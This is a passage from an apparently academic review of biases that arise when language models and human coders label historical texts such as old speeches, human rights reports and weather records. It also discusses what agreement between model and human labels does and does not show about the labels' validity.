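Human standards also change, which matters because researchers check a model's labels against human ones. The best-known dispute about such a change in political science concerns torture and killing by governments. Scholars score countries by reading the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International, and the average scores hardly changed over 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that governments had improved but the organisations had become stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places, and classifying more acts as abuse.

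A 1999 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights is direct evidence that standards rose. The court said that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" could count as torture in future. The State Department's reports also got longer. The section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. Coders gave Guatemala the score for frequent torture in both years, but the two reports may describe different amounts of torture.

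Fariss compared two statistical models. Both assume that each country has an unobserved level of respect for rights each year, θ, and that the sources reflect this level with some error. For each source, the probability of a score of k or lower is F(αₖ − βθ). F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, β is how strongly the source's scores depend on θ, and αₖ is the cut point between score k and the next one up. A stricter standard moves the cut points, so the same conduct gets a worse score.

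The first model keeps all cut points fixed. The second lets them change from year to year for scores based on the annual reports, but keeps them fixed for records of events such as genocide and political executions, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. Estimated respect for rights barely changes in the first model, but in the second it declines until the late 1970s and then improves. The second model also fits the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Its cut points for political imprisonment showed no trend, as one would expect, since Amnesty had set out to document political imprisonment from the start. Fariss claims that abuse became rarer while its definition widened, so the scores stayed flat.

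Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replied that the improvement came from the records of mass killing. They replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got an identical upward trend. Their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* shows similar trends from just five indicators of mass killing. The improvement disappeared when they allowed every indicator to have a similar influence.

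Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that his critics had looked for the changing standard in how academics turn the reports into scores, when it lies in how the organisations write them. He also defended his conclusion with simulations and further models.

The test with random numbers is still damaging. Fariss's correction depends on mass killing and lesser abuses reflecting the same underlying level of repression. If governments stopped massacring people but went on torturing prisoners, the difference could appear in his model as stricter reporting. But taking the flat scores at face value means assuming that the reports kept the same standard for decades, which is hard to believe after the court's ruling. The scores alone can't separate a change in conduct from a change in standards, which requires a measure whose meaning stayed fixed.

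Scholars of democracy are having a similar argument. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* (2024) recounts that Little and Meng suspect coder bias could explain the apparent worldwide decline of democracy. Knutsen and colleagues reply that the supposedly objective indicators also rest on human decisions. Recorded votes, such as those on women's suffrage in 1867 and 1917, might provide a fixed point to compare with the attitudes measured in old speeches, though MPs don't always vote the way they talk.

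### Concepts that widen as cases become rarer

Human rights organisations had reasons to raise their standards, but people may also change a standard without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had previously called not blue. Participants who kept seeing the original mix did not change how they judged the dots.

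Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. In two further experiments, participants started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening ones became rarer, and rejected more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rarer. Levari and colleagues tried the warnings and payments only with dots, so these might work better for moral judgements.

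If coders read old speeches about women in date order, and open contempt becomes rarer from one decade to the next, they may begin to flag milder remarks. Measured sexism will then fall too slowly or not at all. Shuffling the speeches is an easy precaution, because the mix of open contempt and milder remarks no longer changes as the coders work. Shuffling can't undo a wider change in norms that the coders bring with them, nor one brought by the people who write the standards for evaluating AI models.

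Rarity can widen a concept, but people searching images for a target usually become more cautious when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that which effect appears depends critically on whether people get feedback on each answer. Coders of old speeches seldom get such feedback, since their own labels serve as the correct answers. They are therefore more like the people judging dots, whose concept widened when targets became rare.

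A model that labels each speech in a separate prompt retains nothing from the previous speeches, so its standard can't widen this way during a run. But if the human coders' standard did widen, comparing the model's labels with theirs would make the model look too lenient on the later speeches.

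## Why a present-day model misreads the past

When a model's errors lean in one direction, the cause must lie in its training, the prompt or the text, and researchers have proposed several possibilities. The model may have difficulty interpreting old language, or patterns learned from recent text may affect its answer more than the words of the speech do. It may apply a label in a different sense from the one intended, or post-training may make it less likely to give some answers. Its answers may also reflect information from training about who is speaking and what happened next.

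These causes need different remedies. Modernising the language of a speech might help a model with difficult prose, but it would not remove the model's hindsight. Not every cause amounts to presentism, because a model that can't follow a sentence from 1650 will make mistakes that don't necessarily reflect present-day attitudes.

### Difficult language

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, tested how much style alone affects a label. They took 200 short modern texts already labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each text in the written English of several earlier periods, and a small classifier trained on modern text then labelled every version. The classifier got 82% of the originals right, with an F1 of 0.67, but its performance dropped sharply as the style became more archaic.

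The same 200 texts appear in every period, so a change of subject can't explain the decline. But the rewriting may have altered the emotion along with the style. A cheerful modern message could come out merely polite in seventeenth-century prose, and a classifier that detected the change would be scored as wrong because the original label still counted as correct. Johansen and colleagues expect the opposite bias, because a modern model's imitation of old prose is probably easier to read than genuine old prose. The test may therefore understate the problem.

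Their other exercise used 200 real seventeenth-century paragraphs, drawn at random from English books of the Civil War and the years after it. GPT-5.5 and the researchers each marked every paragraph for the same six emotions and for irony. Over the six emotions, the model's accuracy averaged 0.94, but its F1 averaged only 0.69. Its F1 for irony was 0.60. Each emotion is rare in these paragraphs, which inflates the accuracy. If each F1 averages the scores for "present" and "absent", as macro-averaging usually does, the score for "present" alone was about 0.4.

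These numbers aren't evidence that the age of the text caused the errors, because the exercise had no modern paragraphs for comparison. GPT-5.4, a slightly older model, had an F1 of 0.50 on the modern texts in the rewriting exercise. That task required choosing one of six emotions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but emotions are evidently hard to label in text from any period.

One disagreement between GPT-5.5 and the researchers helps show what went wrong. In 1660 the royalist Thomas Forde published a letter about the execution of Charles I. In it, he claims that the men who most wanted the king dead now wish him alive again and would gladly carve *Utinam viveres* ("if only you were living") on his statue. GPT-5.5 labelled the passage angry and sad, while the researchers labelled it sad and ironic. According to the Roman historian Suetonius, people wrote these words on the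 statue of Brutus, who had driven out Rome's kings, to protest against Julius Caesar. The passage is ironic because Forde used a slogan against kings to mourn one.

The other passage comes from a 1647 pamphlet in which the witch-finder Matthew Hopkins answers his critics' objections one by one. The sampled paragraph begins partway through one answer, where Hopkins recalls that 29 people were condemned at once and that witches had sent the Devil in the shape of a bear to kill him. It continues into the next objection, that many poor people have natural warts and shouldn't be condemned for them. GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph sad. The researchers chose anger and fear, because Hopkins hated and feared the people he accused and expressed no regret about the hangings.

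Missing context is a simpler explanation for this error than presentism and may account for much of it, even though a reader today finds the hangings sad and Hopkins evidently didn't. The objection does express pity, and the paragraph, which a program had cut out at a line break, gives little sign that Hopkins quotes it only to answer it. Johansen and colleagues concede that they drew on the rest of the pamphlet and on modern scholarship, neither of which the model received. A human coder given the same fragment might have made the same mistake.

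Spelling seems to be a minor part of the difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked where witnesses expressed certainty or doubt in a small collection of Early Modern English depositions, once in the original spelling and once in a modernised version. It reached moderate agreement with human annotators, though it did less well than they did, and the original spelling didn't significantly impair its performance. This fits the two close readings, where modern spelling would not have helped with the difficulties, which were an allusion and who was speaking.

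### Expectations formed on recent text

A model's prior matters most when a text is ambiguous. It is hard to tell whether the prior has distorted a label for an attitude, because the label is checked against a person's reading, which may have its own bias. Weather makes a cleaner test because how cold a month was in 1650 does not depend on what anyone thinks now.

Climate historians have long converted descriptions in chronicles, diaries and newspapers into a monthly temperature index. It runs from −3 for very cold to +3 for very warm, relative to a local baseline. They calibrate it using periods that have both written descriptions and thermometer readings. The index is imperfect because experts had to interpret the documents, but it shows whether a model's estimates are too warm or too cold.

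*Who Warmed the Archives?* used this index to test six models on 702 quotations from German sources of 1500 to 2000. The quotations from before 1900 were split equally among cold, neutral and warm months in each period, so a change in the climate itself could not cause a drift in the errors. The 402 later quotations came from an existing test set without this balance. Each model gave every quotation a temperature score, and the study calculated how the error changed with the year of the source.

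Every model's scoring error moved in the warm direction as the texts became more recent. The shift ranged from 0.13 index points per century (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Gemini's scores were on average 0.3 points too cold for the sixteenth century and 1.0 point too warm for 1900 to 1949.

The study tested whether the models were adjusting to dates in the quotations by removing four-digit years and phrases such as *Anno Domini* and running four of the models again. The drift stayed almost the same or grew, at 96% to 122% of its original size. The paper concludes that the error probably comes from a present-day prior rather than a correct inference about the period.

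The pattern of the errors does not fit that conclusion well. A single present-day expectation of warm weather should raise the scores for every century. If the models relied on it more when the text was harder to read, they should have overestimated warmth most in the oldest quotations, but they scored those too cold. In all six models, the errors also became less warm after 1950, when an expectation based on global warming should have been strongest.

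Even without the dates, the models may instead have recognised old German from spellings such as *schney* for *Schnee* (snow), and expected weather in the past to be cold. That would be a stereotype about the past, almost the opposite of treating the past like the present. Among other possible causes, the paper mentions that two-digit years and the format of later statistical reports stayed in the text, and that words for frost or a mild winter may have changed meaning over five centuries. The experiment shows that the error varies with the date of the source, but it doesn't establish why.

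The effect is also small in that the year accounts for only 1% to 5% of the variation in errors (an r² of 0.01 to 0.05). The errors averaged 1.3 to 1.9 points on the seven-point scale, and most of that had nothing to do with the date. But a small r² is less reassuring for a trend than for a single label, because a drift doesn't average out. Over five centuries, a drift of 0.13 to 0.34 points per century adds up to 0.6 to 1.7 points, which could easily hide a change in the climate or create the appearance of one.

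Chatbots are trained to have approved opinions about values, but not about historical weather such as the winter of 1740. For attitudes, the closest equivalent to the weather case would be a learned association between the past and prejudice. A model with this association might label an ambiguous speech from 1900 as hostile simply because it sounds old. The measured decline in hostility would then be too steep, as it would be if the model had applied today's norms. But telling the model to use the norms of 1900 might make this error worse.

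### The model's own idea of a label

A codebook can define "hostile" in an unusual way, but the model was trained on text that uses the word in many other contexts. Two audits from 2026, both using modern text, tested how far a written definition can change how a model applies a familiar label.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on six collections of online comments that define toxic or hateful content differently. Some definitions require an attack on a group, while one for video games covers any disruptive behaviour. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a definition labelled that collection more accurately (correlation 0.41 after adjusting for each collection's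 difficulty, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Memorising the comments gave no such advantage.

They also tested whether a better prompt could correct mistakes. Each model first labelled comments using only the name of the category. Adding the definition, some labelled examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the errors. Of the errors in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence, 20.8% were corrected.

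Errors could also persist for reasons other than a fixed idea of toxicity. Some comments were single words from a game chat, such as "noob", which nobody could judge without context. Some reference labels are also probably wrong, and a model that applied the right definition to those comments would be marked wrong. Casanova and colleagues checked this with a collection designed to reduce bias in the labels, and every model still corrected fewer than half of its errors.

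The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. Narrow definitions borrowed from another collection lowered the share of comments the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. Average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a researcher who gave a model the wrong definition would not be able to tell from its confidence scores.

A model that follows definitions readily isn't necessarily more accurate. Given a definition of hate speech written for Twitter, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy had been 78%, so the gain and the loss were each about 16 percentage points and roughly cancelled out.

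Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, set up a more direct conflict by moving definitions between labels in three codebooks for political text, so that the description of a march, say, might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then label marches "rally", while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words should still label them "march". The table shows the answers of their main model, Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements.

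| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original meaning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US news reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The model's answers matched the original meaning more often than the definition every time, but on two of the three codebooks most answers matched neither. In a smaller test with a single rearrangement, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a smaller share of answers that matched neither. It followed the moved definition in 24.5% of cases on both the protest and the violence reports, more often than Mistral-7B did, but never on the manifestos. On all three it still kept the original meaning far more often. Further training on human labels would have looked like an improvement to a researcher who checked only accuracy,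 because it made the smaller models more accurate on the normal task. But it also made them keep the original meanings more often, with no reliable gain in following the definitions.

The test is rather artificial. A person who found the definition of a march under "rally" might suspect a printing error and follow the label too, and the audit had no human coders for comparison. The artificial design may also explain why the two audits seem to disagree about how much definitions matter. Casanova and colleagues made a word's definition broader or narrower, and models could adjust to that, while Mishra and colleagues supplied definitions that contradicted what the word means.

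A codebook for old speeches can narrow a word's usual meaning or contradict it. Telling a model to count only violent abuse as "hostile" narrows the meaning. Telling it that a speech calling Africans childlike is "not demeaning", because most white readers of 1860 found it unremarkable, comes close to contradicting it. The audits suggest that the second instruction would be much harder for models to follow. Adding examples that match the codebook may partly help, since examples had a stronger effect than definitions in the audits. When every definition had moved and the examples in the prompt matched the new scheme, Mistral-7B's F1 under that scheme rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

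### Post-training and the acceptable answer

Survey respondents often give answers they think others will approve of, which psychologists call social-desirability bias. Post-training rewards a model for acceptable answers, so it might bias the model's labels in a similar way. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for signs of this in three small models, each with about seven billion parameters. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony.

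The models made opposite mistakes on offensive language and hate speech. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the inoffensive ones. On hate speech, Mistral missed just 5% but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets, and Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 53%. On abortion, all three models chose "none" too often. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way and the other two 43.9% each.

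Social desirability is a weak explanation for the first set of results because it would fit almost any outcome. It could explain why a model seldom calls anything offensive, since the label is unpleasant, and also why a model constantly flags hate speech, since failing to flag it could look like tolerance. Mistral and Qwen2.5 may instead apply a broad definition of hate speech, like the models that Casanova and colleagues tested.

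The drift towards "none" on abortion fits social desirability better, since developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides. But here too, a cautious reader of a short, indirect tweet might choose "none" without trying to please anyone. One of Kotte's prompts described the model as committed to safety and to avoiding harm, which should have made the error worse if social desirability caused it. The error did get worse for Mistral, whose estimate of opposition fell from 43.9% to 37.1%, and slightly worse for Zephyr, but Qwen2.5's estimate rose to 46.1%.

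The result comes from 280 tweets about one issue. Kotte notes that the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the three models also differ in their original training. A better test would run one model on the same texts before and after post-training.

Whatever its cause, one of these errors shows that a model can estimate the overall share correctly in one period and still mismeasure change. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful, which was exactly right, but only because two kinds of error canceled out. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. If the true share fell to 20% and the error rates stayed the same, the errors would no longer cancel. Zephyr would report about 33%, so a drop of 23 points would look like a drop of 10.

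No comparable test exists for old speeches. A bias towards neutral labels would make strong opinions of the past look milder, and over-flagging would make ordinary speech look worse. Since the three models disagree about recent tweets, post-training probably doesn't shift measured historical trends in a single direction.

### Hindsight and the speaker's name

In October 1938 many British MPs welcomed the Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany. Anyone who knows that war broke out eleven months later may find their speeches naive or worse. This hindsight concerns facts more than norms, but it makes the period standard harder to apply, much as present-day norms do, because the speakers didn't have those facts.

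The best tests of hindsight come from finance, where researchers want to know whether a model is forecasting or remembering. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data from 2005 onwards and asked for hypotheses about the market, each with a direction. Every snapshot came in four versions:

- with its date and other background information;
- with the date but no other identifying background;
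- with neither;
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia measured how much more pessimistic models' output was about 11 crisis months, such as those after the bank failures of September 2008, than about 36 calm months. If the models had used only the data, the date should have made no difference.

Adding the date alone made a large difference for many models. It widened the gap between crisis and calm months in all six of the models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 that the test could measure. With false dates, the models were more pessimistic about whichever months carried a crisis date. The effect was largest in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gap was 49.5 percentage points wider when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. The models were recalling what a period was like, even when the data they were given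 came from another one.

Size doesn't explain the difference between older and newer models, since a recent model that uses only about three billion parameters at a time also reacted to the date. Jia couldn't identify the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that newer models will be free of hindsight.

Removing dates helps only partly. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other background information widened the gap by 19.4 points, more than the 14.4 points from the date itself. Jia treats estimates based on hidden dates as a lower bound, because the model still has the knowledge that the date would have triggered. With its names, laws and turns of phrase, a parliamentary speech contains far more clues than a table of economic data. This may be why removing the years from the German weather quotations made so little difference.

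Instructing a model to ignore later information doesn't work well either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to forecast past events using only what was known before a certain date. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about as well as they did on events that took place after their training. None of the attempts achieved this, and Jia reports a remaining performance gap of 52%.

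The speaker's identity can also influence a label, and here the evidence does concern attitudes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took an earlier experiment on human coders and repeated it with four language models. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013, and asked the models whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The models saw each statement first without a party and then attributed to each of four parties. A typical statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", with the party's name inserted after "We".

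The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement "positive" when it was attributed to the Greens, and 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative" when it was attributed to the far-right Freedom Party. These two party names had also affected the human coders' labels, but the names of the two centre parties had not. All four names affected the models' labels, though the centre-right party's name had only a weak effect. In the analysis that allows the closest comparison, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 for models. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these effect sizes may no longer hold.

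The obvious precaution is to hide the names from the model. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* found that this helped somewhat with modern sentences.

In a 2025 paper, changing only the politicians' names in political sentences, in six languages, changed the models' sentiment labels. Replacing the real names with fictional but plausible ones made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

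Hiding party names in old speeches removes evidence that a historian would use to work out what a vague phrase meant. A label that takes the speaker's party into account isn't necessarily biased, but the model may have the wrong associations for the period. In the US Congress of 1866, Republicans led the push for Black civil rights and most Democrats opposed it. A model that relied on what it had learned about today's parties could misread both. Dates pose the same dilemma, since a coder needs the date to apply the standard of the period, but a model that sees it may judge the speech with hindsight.

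### Evidence from old texts and evidence by analogy

Few of these experiments used texts that were both old and about attitudes.

| Proposed cause | Material tested | Old text? | Attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult language | Emotions and irony in seventeenth-century books | Yes | Partly |
| Expectations from recent text | Weather reports, 1500 to 2000 | Yes | No |
| The model's own idea of a label | Online comments, news reports, manifestos | No | Partly |
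| Post-training | Tweets | No | Yes |
| Hindsight | US economic data from 2005 | No | No |
| The speaker's party | Austrian manifestos, 1986 to 2013 | Fairly recent | Yes |

The difficulty of older text is the explanation with the most direct support, because models also did worse on the older German parliamentary speeches about migrants, though there was no evidence that their errors leaned towards present-day norms. The Austrian experiment shows that a party's name can change how models label an attitude in statements up to about forty years old, but not that the models' associations with the party were out of date.

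The other causes rest on analogy for now, and some of the analogies are stronger than others. A model's tendency to keep using its own definition of "hostile" does not depend on the text being recent, so it would be surprising if that tendency disappeared when the speech came from 1900. The analogy between economic data and attitudes is weaker, because information about the outcome directly helps a model predict a market but helps much less in deciding whether a speaker was hostile to immigrants.

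A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Historians would first label old and recent speeches by the norms of a named group at the time of each speech. Researchers could then change one thing at a time: modernise the language, hide the date or the speaker, replace a loaded label such as "racist" with a neutral code, or use the model as it was before post-training. If a change reduced a one-sided error in the old speeches but made little difference to the recent ones, that would suggest which explanation was right.

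## What agreement between models and human coders shows

Researchers usually defend a model's labels by showing that they match the labels people give. In political science this evidence goes back to 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) at sorting texts by relevance, stance, topic and framing. ChatGPT received short descriptions of the categories and no labelled examples. In 2025, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 103 papers that used or tested language models in social science and found that 88% recommended models for annotation.

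Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, were more doubtful, because political scientists often define familiar words in unfamiliar ways. One codebook for violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a clash between civilians, so a mob that beats up police officers counts as a "violent political demonstration". Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had trouble following this codebook and two others, and further training on human labels improved their results by up to 55%. Halterman and Keith suspected that models can apply the general meaning of a concept instead of the codebook's definition, and Mishra and colleagues later found this with the same three codebooks.

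Those models were small even for 2024. In 2026, Nakamura and colleagues tried the Pakistani codebook on 100 reports, with 12 categories to choose from. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels. Three PhD students who had read the same instructions averaged only 0.46.

### Fourteen studies coded again

The Pakistani test was a side check in a much larger project. Nakamura and colleagues took 13 studies from three leading political science journals, added one on climate change and security as a hard case, and drew 100 texts at random from each. Each task was to decide whether a text fitted one concept, such as fiscal policy or negative campaigning. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, coded all 1,400 texts. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, also coded every text, without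 discussing difficult texts with each other. Few of the original studies had published their coding instructions, so the team wrote new codebooks based on the articles, starting from drafts by GPT-5.5.

The students agreed closely on some concepts and only about as often as chance would predict on others. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in Parliament, where the codebook didn't make clear whether a minister's routine praise for a colleague counts as emotive. The models also had trouble with the tasks on which the students disagreed.

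| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the students (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse than the rest. The models disagreed with each other more often about texts that divided the students. In the tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly drawn model labels differed about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split.

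The project also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and half were the ones they agreed on least. On these texts, agreement with the students averaged an alpha of 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

Specialists found the same texts difficult. Five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise each coded the 20 texts from either the climate study or a study of World Bank loans. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models coded consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. Coin flips would produce 50% agreement. The sample is tiny, with only ten contested texts per study. But the team chose the texts using only the models' answers, so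 the selection did not guarantee that the experts would agree less on the contested ones.

A better codebook helped in the one case the team tried, advice to American presidents during Cold War crises. Clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too, though two small ones got worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model's label differs.

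That is convincing for the texts they used. But a clear rule raises agreement whether or not it is a good rule. Everyone who followed the rule "Code any praise of women's moral purity as sexist" would agree almost perfectly about the MP of 1867, but they would all be applying the present standard.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

For texts that stay ambiguous under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i has the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the codebook leaves more than one defensible answer. With N texts, the share that has the label lies between

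(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ].

Counting every ambiguous text as a "no" gives the lower figure, and counting every one as a "yes" gives the upper figure. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 speeches from 1850 are clearly hostile and 100 are ambiguous, while 200 of 1,000 speeches from the year 2000 are clearly hostile and 50 are ambiguous. The share of hostile speeches was between 25% and 35% in 1850 and between 20% and 25% in 2000, so it may have fallen by anywhere from 0 to 15 percentage points.

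Having people read every text for ambiguity would defeat the purpose of using a model, so the method estimates ambiguity from disagreement among models and corrects the estimate with a random sample that people read. The team tried this on the climate study, which asked whether the Security Council's permanent members are more likely than other states to present climate change as a security threat, and whether small island states are less likely. They read 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. An estimated effect could change direction depending on how one labelled such passages, although conventional analyses of the same 4,525 passages had given much more precise answers.

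These bounds account only for labels that somebody doubted. If every reader and model confidently labels the 1867 speech sexist, the method treats that label as certain. A study with many such speeches could report narrow bounds around a presentist estimate.

### Medieval advice to rulers

Only one of the 14 collections is clearly historical. It comes from Blaydes, Grimmer and McQueen's 2018 study of "mirrors for princes", books of advice to Christian and Muslim rulers. Coders decided whether a translated passage gave practical guidance on governing. The students agreed on 75% of the passages, with an alpha of 0.36, which puts this among the harder tasks. On the 20 passages that crowd workers also coded, alpha with the students was 0.23 for the models and 0.05 for the crowd workers.

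Two of the passages that Nakamura and colleagues list as ambiguous show why the task was hard. In one, from a treatise on kingship, Thomas Aquinas argues that if a people's ultimate purpose were wealth, "a steward should be king of the multitude". The argument is about ruling, but it is hardly practical. In the other, from Fénelon's French novel *Telemachus*, the Cretans offer their crown to the son of Ulysses. The novel dates from 1699, but the codebook described the texts to every coder as medieval.

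The result is weak evidence about presentism because the label was a topic rather than an attitude, a translator had already turned the old language into modern English, and there were no labels based on the norms of the time. Among the other collections, the oldest texts with a stated date are editorials from the National Rifle Association's magazine, starting in 1930. On 20 gun control texts from that study, the models' alpha with the students was −0.16 and the crowd workers' was −0.15, both worse than chance. With so few texts, half of them chosen because the models disagreed on them, it is impossible to tell whether the texts' age affected agreement.

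### Gaps that coders and models fill in

A codebook can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four well-known definitions of a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another includes riots. The report "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" can therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another, and neither label is a mistake. Human coders tend to ask about such cases during a pilot round, which forces the researcher to decide, whereas a model just returns a plausible label.

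Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show what happens when a codebook leaves part of a definition undecided. In their invented country, peaceful protests raise an outcome, such as the opposition's share of the vote, by 1 unit, and violent events lower it by 5. The researcher wants the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, so both the experts and the model count violent events as protests. The simulation's settings imply an estimated effect of about −0.54, which has the wrong sign. Neither a more accurate model nor statistical correction with expert labels helps, because the experts' labels contain the same error. Halterman and Keith chose the settings, and different ones would change the size of the bias but not the mechanism that produces it.

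If a codebook for old speeches doesn't specify whose norms to apply, human coders and models will probably both apply present-day norms, and their labels will match.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) checks two published codebooks for defects. A model's F1 can be low because the model misapplied a clear rule, because the rule was unclear, or because the reference label was wrong, and the score doesn't show which. Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B label a set of documents, found the categories with the most errors, and read a few documents for each pattern of error to find the cause.

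The Pakistani codebook defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but also required that label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added a targeting condition and rewrote the vague "other" category, which raised the F1 for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54 on new documents. Some errors came from inconsistent reference labels rather than the model or the rules. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so a consistent coder would be marked wrong on some of them.

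The other codebook covers how European governments claim credit for the results of summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had apparently settled many cases through unwritten conventions. For old speeches, such conventions could include whose norms to apply, and readers could not tell from a high alpha what the coders had decided.

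Tai and Li caution that their improvements in F1 mean the model reproduces the reference labels better under the new wording, not necessarily that the new wording captures the concept better.

### The argument from agreement

Put as strongly as possible, the case for trusting a model's labels has three premises:

1. With the same codebook, recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.
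2. Agreement among careful people is evidence that their labels are valid.
3. Agreement between a model and those people is evidence of the same kind and strength.

It follows that anyone who accepts human labels as valid should accept the model's labels too. Nakamura and colleagues make a more cautious version of this argument. They call agreement one of several pieces of evidence about validity, and they don't treat human labels as the truth.

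The first premise has good support for recent political texts, though many of the tasks concerned topics, such as taxes, rather than attitudes. It has very little support for old texts. The second premise also requires assuming that the coders' errors are independent.

Suppose two coders label speeches as hostile or not, and each gets 1% wrong at random. They will agree on about 98% of the speeches, because their errors rarely fall on the same speech. If their errors are independent and they do better than guessing, agreement that high shows that both are nearly always right. Now suppose the researcher asked them to apply the standard of the period, but both apply the present standard, which gives a different label for 10% of the speeches. They still agree on 98%, but about 11% of each coder's labels are now wrong.

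It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent when they come from slips of attention, but not when they come from shared norms. The students, crowd workers and experts all live in the present, and the models learned mostly from recent text. If they all read an old speech by today's norms, their agreement stays just as high even when those norms lead them to misread it. The third premise can therefore be true without showing that the models are right, because the present-day readers they match may be wrong.

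Taking a majority vote among models cancels errors that differ from model to model but leaves shared errors in place. In the 14 studies, voting raised the models' alpha with individual students by 0.07 on average. Having people read only the texts on which models disagree is an efficient way to find ambiguity, but it would miss any presentist label that all the models gave. A project on old speeches should also have people read some of the unanimous cases from each period.

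Poor agreement is still a useful warning that the researcher has a problem to fix. When coders split evenly over a label, either at least half of them are wrong or the question has no single answer.

### Consensus about the Cultural Revolution

An experiment on historical interpretation shows that coders can largely agree and still be wrong. Celli and Spathoulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, gave coders 106 short descriptions of decades in places such as ancient Rome, Mongol China and modern Mexico. The coders assigned each decade to a phase in a theory of how societies rise and fall. One version had five phases, from growth to crisis, and the other had three. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The human coders were Italian students with no training in history, with three students coding each version.

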